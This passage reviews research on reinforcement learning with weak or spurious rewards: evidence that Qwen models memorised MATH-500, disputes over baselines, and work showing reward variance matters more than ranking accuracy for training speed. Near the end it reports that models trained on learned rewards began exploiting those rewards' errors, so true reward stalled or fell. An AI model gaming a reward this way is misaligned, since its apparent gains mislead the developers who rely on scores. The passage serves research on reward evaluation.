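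Incorrect rewards are not random, so they need a different explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favours reasoning that is mostly sound. A response must also state a readable answer to receive any reward.

### The dispute over the test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the missing text exactly 54.6 percent of the time and answered correctly 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer benchmark from May 2025, Qwen never reproduced the missing text and answered only 2 percent of the problems correctly.

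This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. To find out whether memorisation also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling answers rather than from mathematical skill.

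That conclusion goes a little too far, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition problems. A habit that helps with one, such as writing code, may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, offer a fairer comparison. The weaker rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

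Wu and colleagues also question the baseline. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with its official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only raised the model to the level it could already reach without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar objection to a list of papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the starting scores in each paper with official or standardised results, and argued that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with a better prompt. The starting model is a fair zero-reward baseline only if the evaluator has looked for a prompt that suits it.

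Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but their 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, adds a third candidate, the strength of the starting model. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

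*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect to find out what models can already do, by training them on random rewards. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model received meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or with instructions for solving a maths problem. The results differed sharply, though the rewards were random in both cases. So training prompts can supply information that the reward does not.

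Whichever explanation is right, an evaluator should measure the starting model and also train it on random rewards. Otherwise the evaluator may credit the recovered reward with effects of the rest of the training procedure.

### Ranking correctly but training slowly

A reward can also fail the retraining test for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. They show that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a language model very slowly if its scores hardly vary among the responses the language model is likely to write.

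They call this spread the reward variance, which is the variance of the score over responses sampled from the current model. If the sampled responses all get nearly the same score, the optimiser has little reason to favour any of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance taken at the start of training and averaged over prompts. This holds for the expected true reward as well as for the score used in training.

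Suppose a model picks B and C about half the time each and A once in 10,000 times. The true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and the recovered rewards are 10, 0.01 and 0. The recovered reward orders every pair correctly, but it barely distinguishes B from C, and the model almost never picks A. The recovered reward's variance over the model's own choices is therefore 0.01, compared with 9 for the true reward, which makes the minimum training time in the theorem nearly ten times as long. An evaluator could detect the problem by computing Pearson's coefficient on the model's own choices, where it is only 0.07.

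Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training comparisons that were between the language model's own responses. The rest were between responses from an existing dataset. They also built a sixth reward model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All rewards were on the same overall scale.

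| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

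Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward even worked better than the true reward. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the model began to exploit the learned reward's errors. A short retraining run can therefore make an inaccurate reward look better than an accurate one.

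Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

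### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of ranked responses, such as RewardBench. Another benchmark, LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, contains about 16,000 human preferences between responses from 20 language models. It also has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses graded for correctness, and rates reward models on 12 measures. These benchmarks take far less compute than training a language model on every candidate reward.

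Razin and colleagues' results suggest that such scores are an unreliable guide to training. Among the five learned rewards in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on dataset responses had the lowest accuracy on the model's own responses and the lowest variance. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that rewards of this kind trained the model poorly and tended to lead it to exploit their errors.

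They also tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, on several starting models from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between starting models and was not always the most accurate one, so no single ranking could have predicted all the results. Accuracy still mattered, because the reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting model, and training with it raised its own score the most without a matching gain in true reward.

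A benchmark score is a better guide if the developer does not plan to train on the reward. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here. For a more relevant estimate for training, a developer can sample responses from the language model being trained and measure both accuracy and reward variance on them.
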